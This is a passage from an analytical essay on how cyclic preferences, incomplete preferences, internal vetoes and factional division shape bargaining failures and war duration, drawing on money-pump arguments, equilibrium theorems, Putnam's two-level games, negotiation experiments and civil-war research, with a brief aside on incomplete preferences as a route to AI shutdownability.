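McKelvey's theorem probably exaggerates the danger. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that a chair can move outcomes towards the centre of the voters' positions much more easily than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. Grofman and Uhlaner, in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, point out that the theory predicts that cycles are common, but observers almost never find them. This may be partly because few groups vote on every pair of options, which a test for cycles requires. Even so, an analyst should treat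 a suspected cycle in a group as an unusual explanation that needs specific evidence.

A divided group can be hard to bargain with even if its preferences don't run in a circle. *Collective Screening* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) models a group that makes repeated offers to an outsider, without knowing how much the outsider would lose by conceding. A tough offer risks refusal, but the reply reveals the size of that loss. Once the members all know it, they agree on the next offer, so those who might be outvoted later have an extra reason to want the information now. They therefore favour the tough offer more often than they would if they alone decided for the group. An outsider who would lose a lot by conceding rejects it, and both sides miss an agreement that would have benefited them. In this model, internal division makes disagreement more likely by adding to a problem of private information.

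### Money pumps

The usual argument against a single actor having cyclic preferences is that a trader could exploit them indefinitely, which philosophers call a money pump. Gustafsson gives the example of a candidate who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it carries more prestige for slightly less pay, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps, she has her original offer and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

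Like the three factions, who give up 0.6 to return to X, the candidate ends up where he started with less. But the dean keeps the candidate's money, so he has a reason to continue. In most disputes, nobody receives what is lost when the question is reopened, or both sides bear the loss, so an outside party has no such reason to keep the cycle going.

The standard reply is that she can plan ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will offer three swaps and will charge only for the last one, from associate back to full professor. She foresees that she would accept the last swap, so taking the associate post means ending up with the full professorship minus the fee. She prefers the assistant post to that, so she accepts the first swap, declines the second and pays nothing.

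This reply does not work against every sequence of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe one that defeats planning. In the candidate's case, the dean first offers to end the talks at once if she pays a small fee to keep the full professorship. If she refuses, the dean will offer her the associate post, and then the assistant post if she refuses again. She knows that she would take the assistant post at the end, so at the second offer she would choose the associate post, which she prefers to it. Her first choice is therefore between the full professorship less the fee and the associate post. She prefers the full professorship, so she pays for something she could have kept for free. If her preferences hold despite price differences of one cent, a longer version can cost her more than a million dollars.

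She loses that money immediately, by accepting the first offer. A pump of this kind worsens her terms but does not prolong the dispute. In another version, the dean repeats each offer she refuses, up to three offers in total, and a candidate who plans ahead makes all three swaps, like the factions with three chances.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider the argument for this repeated version weaker, because it assumes that the candidate would still trust herself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. The calculation for the factions depends on a similar assumption about majorities. If one vote broke the pattern, the factions might no longer expect later votes to follow it, and the prediction of three changes would fail.

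An actor could also escape by resolving to refuse all offers and keeping to that plan. Gustafsson argues that this does not make cyclic preferences rational, because an actor that sticks to a plan against its present preference is irrational, and one that changes its preferences to suit the plan no longer has the cycle. But the other side in a dispute needs to know only whether the actor will keep refusing to reopen the deal, and an irrational habit of keeping its word would be enough to ensure that.

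### Settlements that cyclic preferences allow

Some actors with cyclic preferences have an option that they would not give up for any other. The economist Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1974 that a market can reach equilibrium, with each trader choosing the best bundle it can afford, even if the traders' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. HET Website's *Incomplete and Intransitive Preferences* sets out the main step, which is to show that a single actor has an unbeaten option under these conditions:

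- The options form a closed and bounded set that includes every blend of any two of them.
- If the actor prefers two options to a third, it also prefers every blend of the two to the third.
- The actor never prefers an option to itself.
- A strict preference survives any sufficiently small change in either option.

The last condition fails if, for example, an actor choosing a number from 0 to 1 always prefers the larger number, except that it prefers 0 over 1. The actor then has no best choice. A tiny change, from 1 to 0.999, reverses its preference for 0.

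The ministry's choice between a lease, a sale and joint control fails the first condition because the three deals are separate. If the ministry can draw lots, it can blend them. Suppose it compares two lotteries by which is more likely to produce the deal it prefers when both are drawn. Against a lottery that gives each deal a one-third chance, any other lottery is as likely to produce the better deal as the worse one. The ministry therefore prefers no single deal or other lottery to the equal lottery, although its preferences among the three deals are still cyclic.

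Lotteries help the three factions less. An equal lottery over X, Y and Z is worth 2 to each of them. But a lottery that gives X a one-third chance and Y a two-thirds chance is worth 2.33 to factions 1 and 2, so a majority prefers it. Each of the other two pairs of factions likewise prefers a similar lottery to the equal one. Blending these three lotteries equally gives the equal lottery, so a majority prefers each of the three to the equal lottery but not their blend, which violates the second condition.

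The equal lottery is still easier to protect than any single deal. No alternative gives two factions gains of more than 0.33 each, so a penalty of 0.34 for reopening the agreement is enough to deter every majority. Protecting X takes a penalty of more than 1. The smaller penalty is enough only until the draw, when one of the three deals takes effect. It remains enough if the factions can blend the deals themselves, for example by splitting a territory or taking turns governing it, and value the blend as they would the lottery.

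Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein extended the result to games in 1975. *Existence of Walrasian Equilibria with Discontinuous, Non-Ordered, Interdependent and Price-dependent Preferences* (He and Yannelis, 2015) restates their conditions. Each player's possible actions must form a closed, bounded set that includes all blends of those actions. The actions available to a player given what the others do must also form such a set, and that set must change continuously with the others' actions. Strict preferences must survive small changes in the players' actions, and no player's action may be a blend of available actions that the player prefers to it. Under these conditions, there is at least one combination of actions from which no player would want to depart alone.

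These theorems show that a stable outcome can exist even when preferences are cyclic, but they do not show that the outcome is peace. If two armies each prefer to keep fighting as long as the other does, continued fighting is also an equilibrium. The theorems also do not explain how the players would find an equilibrium.

### Consistent parties that keep outbidding one another

Agreements can keep replacing one another forever even if no party has cyclic preferences and no group takes a vote. The economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen gave an example in 1981, which Coase examines in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*. Two factories pollute the air around a laundry. On its own, the small factory earns $3,000 per period, the large factory $8,000 and the laundry $24,000. If two firms cooperate, their joint profit is $15,000 for the two factories, $31,000 for the small factory and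 the laundry, or $36,000 for the large factory and the laundry. If the laundry pays both factories to close, the three firms have $40,000 to share.

Each firm just wants more money, but however they divide the $40,000, some pair could do better by breaking away. To satisfy all three pairs, the division would have to give them at least $15,000, $31,000 and $36,000, or $82,000 in total. That sum counts each firm twice, so the three firms would need $41,000. Economists say that the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on, is empty.

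Suppose the firms agree on $4,750 for the small factory, $9,750 for the large one and $25,500 for the laundry. The large factory and the laundry can do better by leaving together and taking $10,000 and $26,000. The small factory, back at $3,000, can then win over the large one, because the two can earn $15,000 together instead of their current total of $13,000. The laundry can then outbid one factory for a deal with the other. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would go on making new contracts for ever. The example challenges the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain without cost will reach the most profitable arrangement, whoever is legally liable for the harm. Vind's *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (1992) quotes Aivazian and Callen's conclusion that the theorem "cannot be proved if the core of the game is empty".

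Coase accepted their arithmetic but not their prediction. He followed the contracts through six rounds, assuming that each new pair split its gain equally, and the firms' average profits settled at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333 per period. All three firms would earn more under the original agreement, so they might foresee this and keep to it. Coase did not insist on that argument. It has the same weakness as the argument about foresight among the factions, because a pair that expected its own contract to last would still break away.

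He put more weight on how odd it is to assume that anyone can break a contract at will. Real contracts usually run for a fixed time and carry penalties. In his version, a factory that reopened would owe the laundry $10,000 per period, and if the laundry abandoned one factory for a separate deal with the other, it would owe the abandoned factory $20,000. No firm would then gain by leaving. Much smaller penalties would also be enough. Under the original division, no pair can gain more than $750 per period by breaking away, so a joint fine slightly above that would hold the agreement together.

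## Incomplete preferences and internal vetoes

In the example of deals X, Y and Z, a majority of two factions could always replace whichever deal was in force. If every faction has a veto, the state can't cycle among the deals, because any faction that would lose from a change blocks it. But the vetoes may also prevent the state from leaving a war. Each deal is worth 3 to one faction, 2 to another and 1 to the third. Suppose each faction values continued fighting at 1.5. Each then vetoes the deal it values at 1. Faction 2 vetoes X, faction 3 vetoes Y and faction 1 vetoes Z, so the war continues even though the outside party would accept any of the three deals.

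The factions would all gain by drawing lots among the deals, since an equal lottery is worth 2 to each of them. The war is therefore wasteful in the sense defined earlier. However, the faction that loses the draw gets a deal worth 1, which is less than it gets from fighting, so it will want its veto back. The lottery works only if the factions can give up their vetoes before the draw. Once a deal is in force, the vetoes protect it only if a return to war also needs everyone's consent, which is not the case when an armed faction can resume fighting alone.

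### Why such an actor stays where it is

An actor that changes course only when all its parts agree behaves as if its preferences were incomplete. In the two-way swap test described earlier, one part blocks trading X for Y and another blocks trading Y for X, even when either trade comes with a small bonus.

Conversely, the AI researcher John Wentworth argued in 2019 that any system with incomplete preferences that a trader cannot exploit can be viewed as a committee of sub-agents, each with consistent preferences (recounted in Wentworth and Lorell, *Why Not Subagents?*, 2023). One such system prefers anchovy pizza to mushroom when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom. It never trades one for the other, so a trader cannot charge it for a series of swaps that leaves it with the pizza it started with.

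An actor can behave this way even if it has no internal factions. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that people who cannot settle on one estimate of the odds follow a rule of inertia. They leave the status quo only for an option that is better on every estimate they take seriously.

Suppose A in the running example cannot decide between two estimates of its chance of winning, 0.5 and 0.9. A loses 0.1 by fighting, so a fight is worth 0.4 on the lower estimate and 0.8 on the higher. B still puts A's chance at 0.6 and will concede up to 0.7. If the two are already at war, the war continues, because A will settle only for 0.8 or more. But if they are at peace and A has a share of 0.6, A will not attack, because a fight is worth less than 0.6 on the lower estimate. A's indecision therefore prolongs an existing war but keeps A from starting one.

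Inertia therefore makes conflict less likely to begin but longer once it has begun. Which effect matters more depends on how often disputes turn violent for other reasons, such as an accident or a previous government's decision. The war in this example doesn't count as wasteful under the earlier rule for gaps in an actor's rankings, because A does not rank any share that B would concede above continuing to fight.

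### Whether the parts would close the gaps themselves

Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such a committee is. He and David Lorell argue in a 2023 essay that sub-agents with vetoes gain by making contracts with one another, and that these contracts fill in the missing preferences until the whole system acts like one consistent agent.

In their example, John and David must share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. They value three of the toppings as follows.

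| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could agree in advance that John will drop his veto if David drops his.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, they keep what they have, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. Under the contract, they accept either trade, so they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David. Both gain because they eat anchovy as often as before and get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

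The contract needs adjusting if one offer is more common than the other. If three-quarters of the offers are of pepperoni for anchovy, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25 under the simple contract, so he would not sign it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide how much each person gives up. If David drops his veto with probability one-third, they again eat anchovy as often as before, and each gains 0.25.

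This works whenever an actor prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third option against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. They show that without such a third option, the actor can be described as having a complete ranking with some ties, so it has nothing to gain from a contract.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument implies that internal vetoes will not block peace in a dispute for long, because factions would trade them away. Hard-liners might drop their veto over a border treaty if moderates dropped theirs over the military budget. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and grant that it could fail in several ways. The sub-agents may not agree on how to share the gains. They may also expect different offers, so no set of probabilities appeals to both, although people who disagree about the future can sometimes bet with each other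 instead. The basic version also assumes that the sub-agents plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade.

The contract must also be binding, which is the hardest condition for factions to meet. David benefits if John drops his veto, but once they have anchovy, David would rather keep it than honour his side of the contract. Factions in a state face the commitment problem described earlier, with no court above them to enforce the bargain. The designer of an AI system may be able to fix its parts' preferences before it starts work, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, so their prediction is more plausible for an AI system than for a coalition government.

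Another objection is that an actor can avoid bad outcomes without filling the gaps in its preferences. Some researchers hope to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that allow people to shut them down, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument cast doubt on that plan. In reply, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule for choosing among whole plans. The actor rules out any plan that leads to a worse result than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. If it has mushroom and will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it rules out keeping mushroom because it could have pepperoni. It can stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni without ranking the two. Petersen proves that an actor following this rule never chooses a plan that it ranks below another available one, even under uncertainty.

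One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that the rule only makes the agent complete all its preferences at the start. But even if Petersen is right, the rule helps a single mind more than a group whose members hold real vetoes. Planning ahead is not enough for John and David, because each controls only part of the plan. John knows that David will veto pepperoni once they have anchovy, which would leave John with his least favourite of the three. He therefore vetoes anchovy, and they keep the mushroom pizza.

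### A hard-line faction and the bargaining range

In the first numerical example, A would accept any share of at least 0.5 and B would concede up to 0.7. If a hard-line faction on A's side has a veto and needs at least 0.65, the bargaining range shrinks to 0.65 to 0.7, and a deal is still possible. If the faction needs 0.75, no share is acceptable to both the faction and B, and the parties fight.

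Whether that fight is wasteful depends on why the hard-liners need so much and whether the other faction could compensate them for accepting less. Suppose A has two factions that split equally whatever A obtains, by war or by treaty. War gives A 0.5 on average, or 0.25 for each faction, so the moderates would accept a settlement that gives A 0.5. The hard-liners also value the prestige of fighting at 0.125. They therefore need at least 0.375 from a settlement, which means A must get at least 0.75.

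Together, the factions get 0.625 from the war. Any larger share can make both better off if one can transfer part of its portion to the other. At a share of 0.66, each faction would receive 0.33. If the moderates then give 0.06 to the hard-liners, the hard-liners have 0.39 and the moderates 0.27, and both have more than they would get from the war. B also does better, keeping 0.34 instead of the 0.3 it expects from fighting, so the war is wasteful by the standard set earlier.

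| Share the hard-liners need | Range without payments | Least share A needs with payments | Is a war wasteful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.575 | Yes |
| 0.75 | Empty | 0.625 | Yes |
| 0.95 | Empty | 0.725 | No |

Without payments between its factions, A needs as much as its most demanding faction. With payments, it needs only the average of what the two factions require, because they divide its share equally. If the hard-liners demand 0.95, the moderates could not buy them off with anything B would concede. If the hard-liners care about something for which they would take no payment, such as a holy site, no settlement at 0.7 or below is better for them than war, and a war over a demand of 0.75 is not wasteful either. An observer who sees only that a faction has blocked a treaty can't tell these cases apart without knowing what else the faction had been offered.

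### Tied hands

A veto that leaves some of the range intact can benefit the side that has it. If A and B usually settle in the middle of the range, A gets 0.6 without the hard-liners. If the hard-liners require at least 0.65, A gets 0.675, the middle of the remaining range. The moderates also gain, although they would have accepted less.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), writing that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". He gave the example of an American executive constrained by law. He added that such a position may demand more than the other side can concede and lead to stalemate. In the numerical example, A's terms improve as the hard-liners' demand rises towards 0.7, but a demand of 0.71 leads to a war worth 0.5 to A.

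*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) built Schelling's point into a general account of negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each must win approval at home, whether from a legislature, an army or a trade union. Putnam calls the agreements that would win this approval a side's win-set. Those at home can only accept or reject an agreement, because any amendment reopens the talks. A deal must lie in both win-sets, so smaller win-sets make a deal less likely. If a deal is reached, however, a side with a small win-set tends to get better terms. During the talks on the Panama Canal treaty, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept it.

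When two sides both bind themselves, they can rule out every agreement, even if either constraint alone would have left some possible, as the incompatible vows in the first section did. Putnam describes the talks between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands War in similar terms. One government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and he considers war virtually inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap. For the case to support the claim that vetoes can cause a war, it must be true that the two governments would have kept one of those agreements had they been free to choose, which is hard to establish.

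Internal disagreement can also make a deal possible. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free US oil prices by the end of 1980. According to Putnam, a powerful minority within each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding, but could not have prevailed without foreign pressure. A united German government opposed to the stimulus would have been harder to persuade. Putnam's account depends on a judgement about what the governments would have done without the summit. Despite their divisions, though, they kept nearly all of their promises.

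A leader who benefits from being a tough negotiator can have reason to prolong a dispute. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models negotiations between states when voters choose leaders with future bargaining in mind. In the model, hawks may reject deals that would benefit both sides in the short term, and in extreme cases they accept worse deals than doves would. Hawks plausibly reject these deals because voters have less need of a tough negotiator once the dispute is over. If so, the rejection reflects the leader's stable wish to stay in office and is not evidence of incomplete preferences.

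### When nobody knows what the home side will accept

If both negotiators know exactly what each home side will accept, a veto should never lead to a failed vote. They would either sign something that passes or recognise that nothing can. Putnam acknowledges in a footnote that his discussion of failed votes assumes some uncertainty about the win-sets. He calls it involuntary defection when a negotiator makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it approved at home. For example, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan could not keep a promise about textiles he had made to President Nixon.

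Keisuke Iida's *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993) distinguishes uncertainty within a country from uncertainty between countries. When only the foreign side is unsure of the domestic constraint, the negotiator may or may not get better terms, but approval does not become difficult. Approval is no longer guaranteed when there is uncertainty inside the country about what the domestic actors want. In *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (1996), Iida again found that incomplete information about domestic actors' preferences was crucial to failed ratification.

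Suppose we change the running example so that A's legislature has a 60% chance of accepting a share of 0.55 and otherwise needs 0.68. Neither negotiator knows which share it requires. B makes one final offer, and a rejected treaty means war. An offer of 0.68 is sure to pass and leaves B with 0.32. An offer of 0.55 leaves B with 0.45 if it passes and 0.3 if it fails, an average of 0.39. B therefore makes the lower offer, A's negotiator signs it, and the legislature votes it down 40% of the time.

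A still does better on average with the legislature than without it. A expects 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.53, whereas B would have offered an unconstrained A only 0.5. Iida likewise found that constrained negotiators may have higher expected payoffs even when approval is uncertain. A country with consistent preferences might therefore keep a rule that leads to war two times in five.

If A's negotiator knew that the legislature needed 0.68, he would refuse 0.55 at the table, so the legislature would never vote it down. But the talks might still break down, because B could not tell whether the legislature would really reject 0.55. This is the problem of private information described in the first section. Iida's result is about approval of signed agreements, so it does not show that foreign uncertainty is harmless.

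Uncertainty about a vote explains a short breakdown better than a long war. If the parties can resume talks after a rejection, B learns something from it about what the legislature needs and can offer more. B cannot fully rely on this information, since a legislature that would accept 0.55 has reason to vote no once in the hope of getting 0.68. But a dispute would last for years this way only if the home side's demands kept changing or the negotiators kept failing to learn them.

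### Many possible outcomes rather than none

Game theorists have also asked whether games between actors with incomplete preferences have stable outcomes. Bade's *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005) keeps the usual definition of equilibrium and proves that an outcome is an equilibrium of such a game exactly when it is an equilibrium under at least one consistent way of filling in the players' missing preferences.

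Suppose A's two estimates of its chance of winning are 0.5 and 0.9, and B has a standing offer of 0.6. Fighting would be worth 0.4 to A under the lower estimate, so it would accept, and 0.8 under the higher one, so it would refuse. Acceptance and refusal are therefore both equilibria for the undecided A, whereas a consistent A that put its chance at 0.6 would have to accept.

Incomplete preferences tend to add possible outcomes. Bade observes that there are usually many equilibria, because a player who cannot rank her options is less likely to find one she prefers to what she has. The standard ways of narrowing down a large set of equilibria do not look very promising here. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2024) show in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* that at least one equilibrium always exists in a class of games where two players take turns, even if their preferences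 are completely opposed. These results count against the claim that an actor with incomplete preferences can't make peace, but they also leave it possible for war to continue where a consistent actor would have settled.

An analyst might try to predict such an actor by estimating how much weight it gives each of its aims. Bade's second theorem supports this method under certain conditions, and her example is a firm that cares about both profits and sales. The method can miss outcomes when the options are few and separate. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) gives an example in which a player's three options are worth 4 and 4, 3 and 6, or 6 and 3 on two criteria. Suppose the criteria are security and trade. Neither lopsided option is better than the balanced one on both, so an actor that cannot weigh one criterion against the other may choose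 the balanced option and stay with it. But whatever fixed weights an analyst assigns, one of the lopsided options scores higher, so a mediator who relied on the weights would never propose the balanced deal. If the actor can draw lots between the lopsided options, it can get an average of 4.5 on each criterion and has reason to give up the balanced one.

These actors also have less reason to stay at an equilibrium than consistent ones do. A consistent player would gain nothing by leaving and would usually lose, but a player with incomplete preferences may be unable to compare leaving with staying. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) argues that Bade's definition of equilibrium is not the only natural one, and notes that players may leave an equilibrium by "free will". Under Bewley's rule they would stay, so the outcome would depend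 on where they started.

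## Divided sides in negotiation experiments and civil wars

Vetoes can improve a side's terms or leave it with no deal, so theory alone does not show whether division within a party usually prolongs a dispute. Psychologists have studied this by asking volunteers to negotiate for groups with hawkish members, who want a competitive approach, and dovish members, who want a cooperative one. The psychologists can assign volunteers to groups at random, but the talks last minutes. Political scientists have compared civil wars that lasted for years, but they could not assign the divisions in those wars at random.

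### Hawkish minorities

In *When Constituencies Speak in Multiple Tongues*, Steinel, De Dreu and colleagues (2007) had participants act as sellers for a group with hawkish and dovish members. In the first experiment, with 61 participants, representatives followed the majority, but a hawkish minority could weaken the influence of a dovish majority, while a dovish minority had no such effect on a hawkish one. The second experiment, with 132 participants, found the same result whether the group had to approve the agreement by majority or unanimous vote. In the third, with 87 participants, the two factions were equally large and the hawks still had more influence. The published version (2009) adds that representatives were more conciliatory only when every member favoured cooperation.

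Vetoes do not easily explain the result about voting rules. A hawkish minority can reject an agreement if approval must be unanimous, but not if a majority is enough. If representatives competed only because they feared rejection, they should have given the hawks much more weight under unanimity. Steinel and colleagues conclude that representatives give hawkish messages more weight than dovish ones. A group whose majority always favours a deal may thus bargain as if it were hostile to one, even when hawks cannot block it.

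These participants did not negotiate with a real counterpart, so the experiments show how competitively a representative behaves but not whether talks fail. *Why hawks fly higher than doves* (Aaldering and De Dreu, 2012) used a negotiation over several issues in which both sides could gain by trading concessions. The majority of each group was either hawkish or dovish, and the minority had either high or low status. Representatives achieved more of the joint gains when the majority was dovish, but only if the hawkish minority had low status. A high-status hawkish minority reduced joint gains as much as a hawkish majority did.

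This qualifies the earlier finding that any hawkish minority is enough. But the two studies measured different things, and a representative who opens with tougher demands may still find good trades later. *Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a review of research since the 1960s, also emphasizes the greater influence of hawkish members.

### One hawkish side or two

Whether a hawkish group harms the talks depends on whom it faces. In *Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (2022), students played union and management representatives negotiating an employment contract by online chat. Each pair negotiated twice over five issues, including salary and contract length. In one negotiation, every point one side gained was a point the other side lost. In the other, each side could get 810 points by trading concessions across issues, compared with 645 by splitting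 the difference on every issue.

Before negotiating, each participant read three messages, either all hawkish or all dovish, that supposedly came from members of their group. Participants could win a €30 bonus if their group approved of the result. The first experiment had 186 participants and paired representatives of similar groups. The second had 220 participants and paired representatives of hawkish groups with representatives of dovish groups.

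| Groups represented | Pairs | No agreement, fixed total | No agreement, trades possible | Average points, trades possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dovish | 47 | 10 (21%) | 4 (9%) | 673 each |
| Both hawkish | 46 | 17 (37%) | 13 (28%) | 634 each |
| One of each | 110 | 16 (15%) | 14 (13%) | 764 for the hawkish side, 576 for the dovish side |

When trades were possible, two hawkish sides failed to reach agreement about three times as often as two dovish sides, a statistically significant difference. When the total was fixed, hawkish pairs again failed more often, but the difference was not significant. *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes* (2018) had already found fewer failures among dovish pairs.

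The averages in the last column count each failure as 495 points per representative. Without the failures, dovish and hawkish pairs each averaged about 689 points. Hawkish groups made agreement less likely, but when their representatives did agree, they scored as well on average as representatives of dovish groups.

When only one side was hawkish, it earned more than the dovish side. Together they earned about as much as two dovish sides, averaging 670 points each. The hawkish side's advantage was clear when the total was fixed, at 651 points to 507, and just short of statistical significance when trades were possible. Putnam's account of tied hands predicts this pattern. The comparison between pairings is weaker than the comparison within either experiment, because the participants were different.

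These experiments do not yet show that division prolongs conflict. Every message a participant read pointed the same way, so the experiments tested how hawkish a group was, not how divided it was. Steinel and colleagues' results suggest that a divided group would have a similar effect to a hawkish one, but that requires a further inference. The experiments also counted a pair as failing if it had not agreed within 25 minutes in the first round of talks or 20 in the second, and some pairs might have agreed with another half-hour.

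Representatives may bargain harder partly because they answer to a group, whatever its members want. In another experiment in the 2022 paper, 319 people recruited online imagined negotiating a patent licence fee for a client. Possible fees rose in steps of $250,000. Some participants read that the client's satisfaction would not affect their pay or their firm's reputation. The lowest fee they would accept was almost half a step below that of participants who read nothing about accountability. There was no sign that this effect depended on whether the client was hawkish or dovish.

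### Conflict within one negotiator

A single person can be inconsistent without having factions to answer to, as when a plaintiff changes her mind on the morning of the hearing. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998), in *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, attribute some of this inconsistency to a conflict between what people want to do and what they think they should do. They use this conflict to explain why a person can seem to consist of several selves, and why people sometimes reverse their ranking of two options when they see each one alone instead of both together.

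For example, a plaintiff comparing two settlements might choose $600 for herself and $800 for the defendant over $500 each, because she thinks she should take the extra $100. But if the unequal offer arrives by itself, she may resent the defendant's larger share and refuse, although she would have accepted the equal offer. Someone who saw only her separate answers could conclude that she wanted equality more than money.

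Bazerman and colleagues' paper develops a theory but does not test it. O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002) tested part of the theory in three studies, in *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*. They found that people distinguish what they want to do from what they think they should do, and that their behaviour is closer to what they want. So if the plaintiff wants to refuse an unequal offer but thinks she should accept it, she will probably refuse.

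This makes inner conflict a less likely cause of long disputes. If the same self nearly always wins, the plaintiff behaves like a consistent actor, and her disputes last because she dislikes unequal offers. Inner conflict would matter more if control passed between the selves during the talks, so that she accepted an offer on Monday and withdrew her acceptance on Tuesday. That would be time inconsistency, and its effects depend on the pattern of her impatience and on whether she can bind herself to her earlier decision.

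Visible mixed feelings can even help the parties. In the three studies in *Unlocking integrative potential*, Rothman and Northcraft (2015) found that people reached agreements with larger joint gains when their negotiating partner expressed ambivalence. They saw the ambivalent partner as submissive, which made them think they could influence the outcome. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Research You Can Use*, the gains were larger than with partners who showed anger or no emotion, but results were inconclusive when the partner showed happiness.

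A negotiator can show mixed emotions without having inconsistent preferences. Someone selling a childhood home, for example, may be sad to leave and still know what price she will accept. The studies therefore show how opponents respond to apparent indecision. Even that response depends on the setting. Lehigh University's *The value of emotional ambivalence* notes that the negotiation must be cooperative and leave room for trades that benefit both sides. In a dispute over a single sum of money, a negotiator who looks submissive may receive lower offers.

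### More parties and longer civil wars

Field studies offer evidence about disputes that last for years. For *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), the political scientist David Cunningham compiled monthly data on every party to each civil war that began after the Second World War. He found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and the length of the war. In his 2011 book, he estimated that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last 13 years as one with two. He repeats this result in the chapter *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace*.

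This does not mean that wars with four veto players last four times as long. Suppose that 10% of wars with two veto players reach 13 years and 40% of those with four do. If the chance of a war ending stays constant over time, the first group lasts about 5.6 years on average and the second about 14, or 2.5 times as long. The estimate also implies that some wars with only two veto players reach 13 years, so a war can be long without many veto players.

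Cunningham gives several reasons why more veto players should make a war longer. Fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, and the parties know less about one another. Alliances shift during the talks, and a party may hold out for better terms while the others sign. These reasons can apply even when every party has consistent preferences.

Cunningham contrasts the civil wars in Rwanda and neighbouring Burundi. In Rwanda, two combatants began talks early, learned from the fighting how much each would have to concede, and signed an agreement that could have ended the war. In Burundi, negotiations began only after years of war, and another decade passed before all the significant rebel groups had left the conflict.

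The Rwandan case also shows that a count of armed parties can miss a disastrous division within one of them. Rwanda had only two combatants, but hard-liners on the government's side opposed the agreement of August 1993, and the genocide began the following April.

### Divided movements and the outbreak of war

Research on self-determination movements, which seek autonomy or independence for a people, examines internal division more directly. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013), the political scientist Kathleen Cunningham compiled annual data on the internal structure of these movements and found that divided movements were much more likely both to enter a civil war and to be in one in any given year. The second result reflects both how often wars begin and how long they last, so it cannot separate the two.

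Her explanation relies on information and commitment problems. For example, a state may not know which concessions would satisfy each part of a divided movement, and if it reaches an agreement with one organisation, it may doubt that the others will respect it. Her earlier article, *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011), is about how states respond to divided separatists. Those responses make divided and united movements harder to compare, because a state that offers the two kinds different concessions also gives them different reasons to fight.

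Kathleen Cunningham's data measure inconsistency within an actor more closely than a count of armed parties does, but still not directly. A movement counts as one actor only if it negotiates as one party, and the organisations in a divided movement may negotiate separately. Her results support the claim that division makes war more likely, but they do not show how much of that effect comes from movements that negotiate as one party.

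### What a count of armed parties measures

The number of parties in a war is a poor measure of how inconsistent each party's preferences are, partly because most new parties did not split from an existing one. Duursma and Fliervoet, in *Fueling Factionalism?*, cite a count by Fjelde and Nilsson (2018) of 149 rebel groups that joined ongoing civil wars between 1975 and 2013. Of these, 59 had split from an existing group and 90 had no known ties to one.

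When a group splits, the number of parties can rise while inconsistency falls. Suppose one faction of a rebel group vetoes autonomy and the other vetoes continued war, so the group as a whole wants neither. If the factions separate, one new group wants autonomy and the other wants to fight on. The war now has another party, but each group may have consistent preferences. Before the split, a count of parties would have included the divided group as only one.

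Some splits may not reflect a disagreement. Duursma and Fliervoet mention Nicholai Lidow's argument that rebel leaders may break up their own group to get more seats at the talks, while keeping control of the parts. A government that counts the delegations would then overestimate how divided the rebels are.

### Whether long wars create more parties

A correlation between the number of parties and the length of a war can also arise because more parties have time to join a long war. Suppose that every war starts with two parties. Each year it has a 10% chance of ending, a 10% chance of gaining another party and an 80% chance of continuing unchanged. These chances don't depend on the number of parties, so extra parties don't affect when a war ends. Yet wars that end with two parties last five years on average, while wars that end with four last 15 and are about nine times as likely to last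 more than 13 years.

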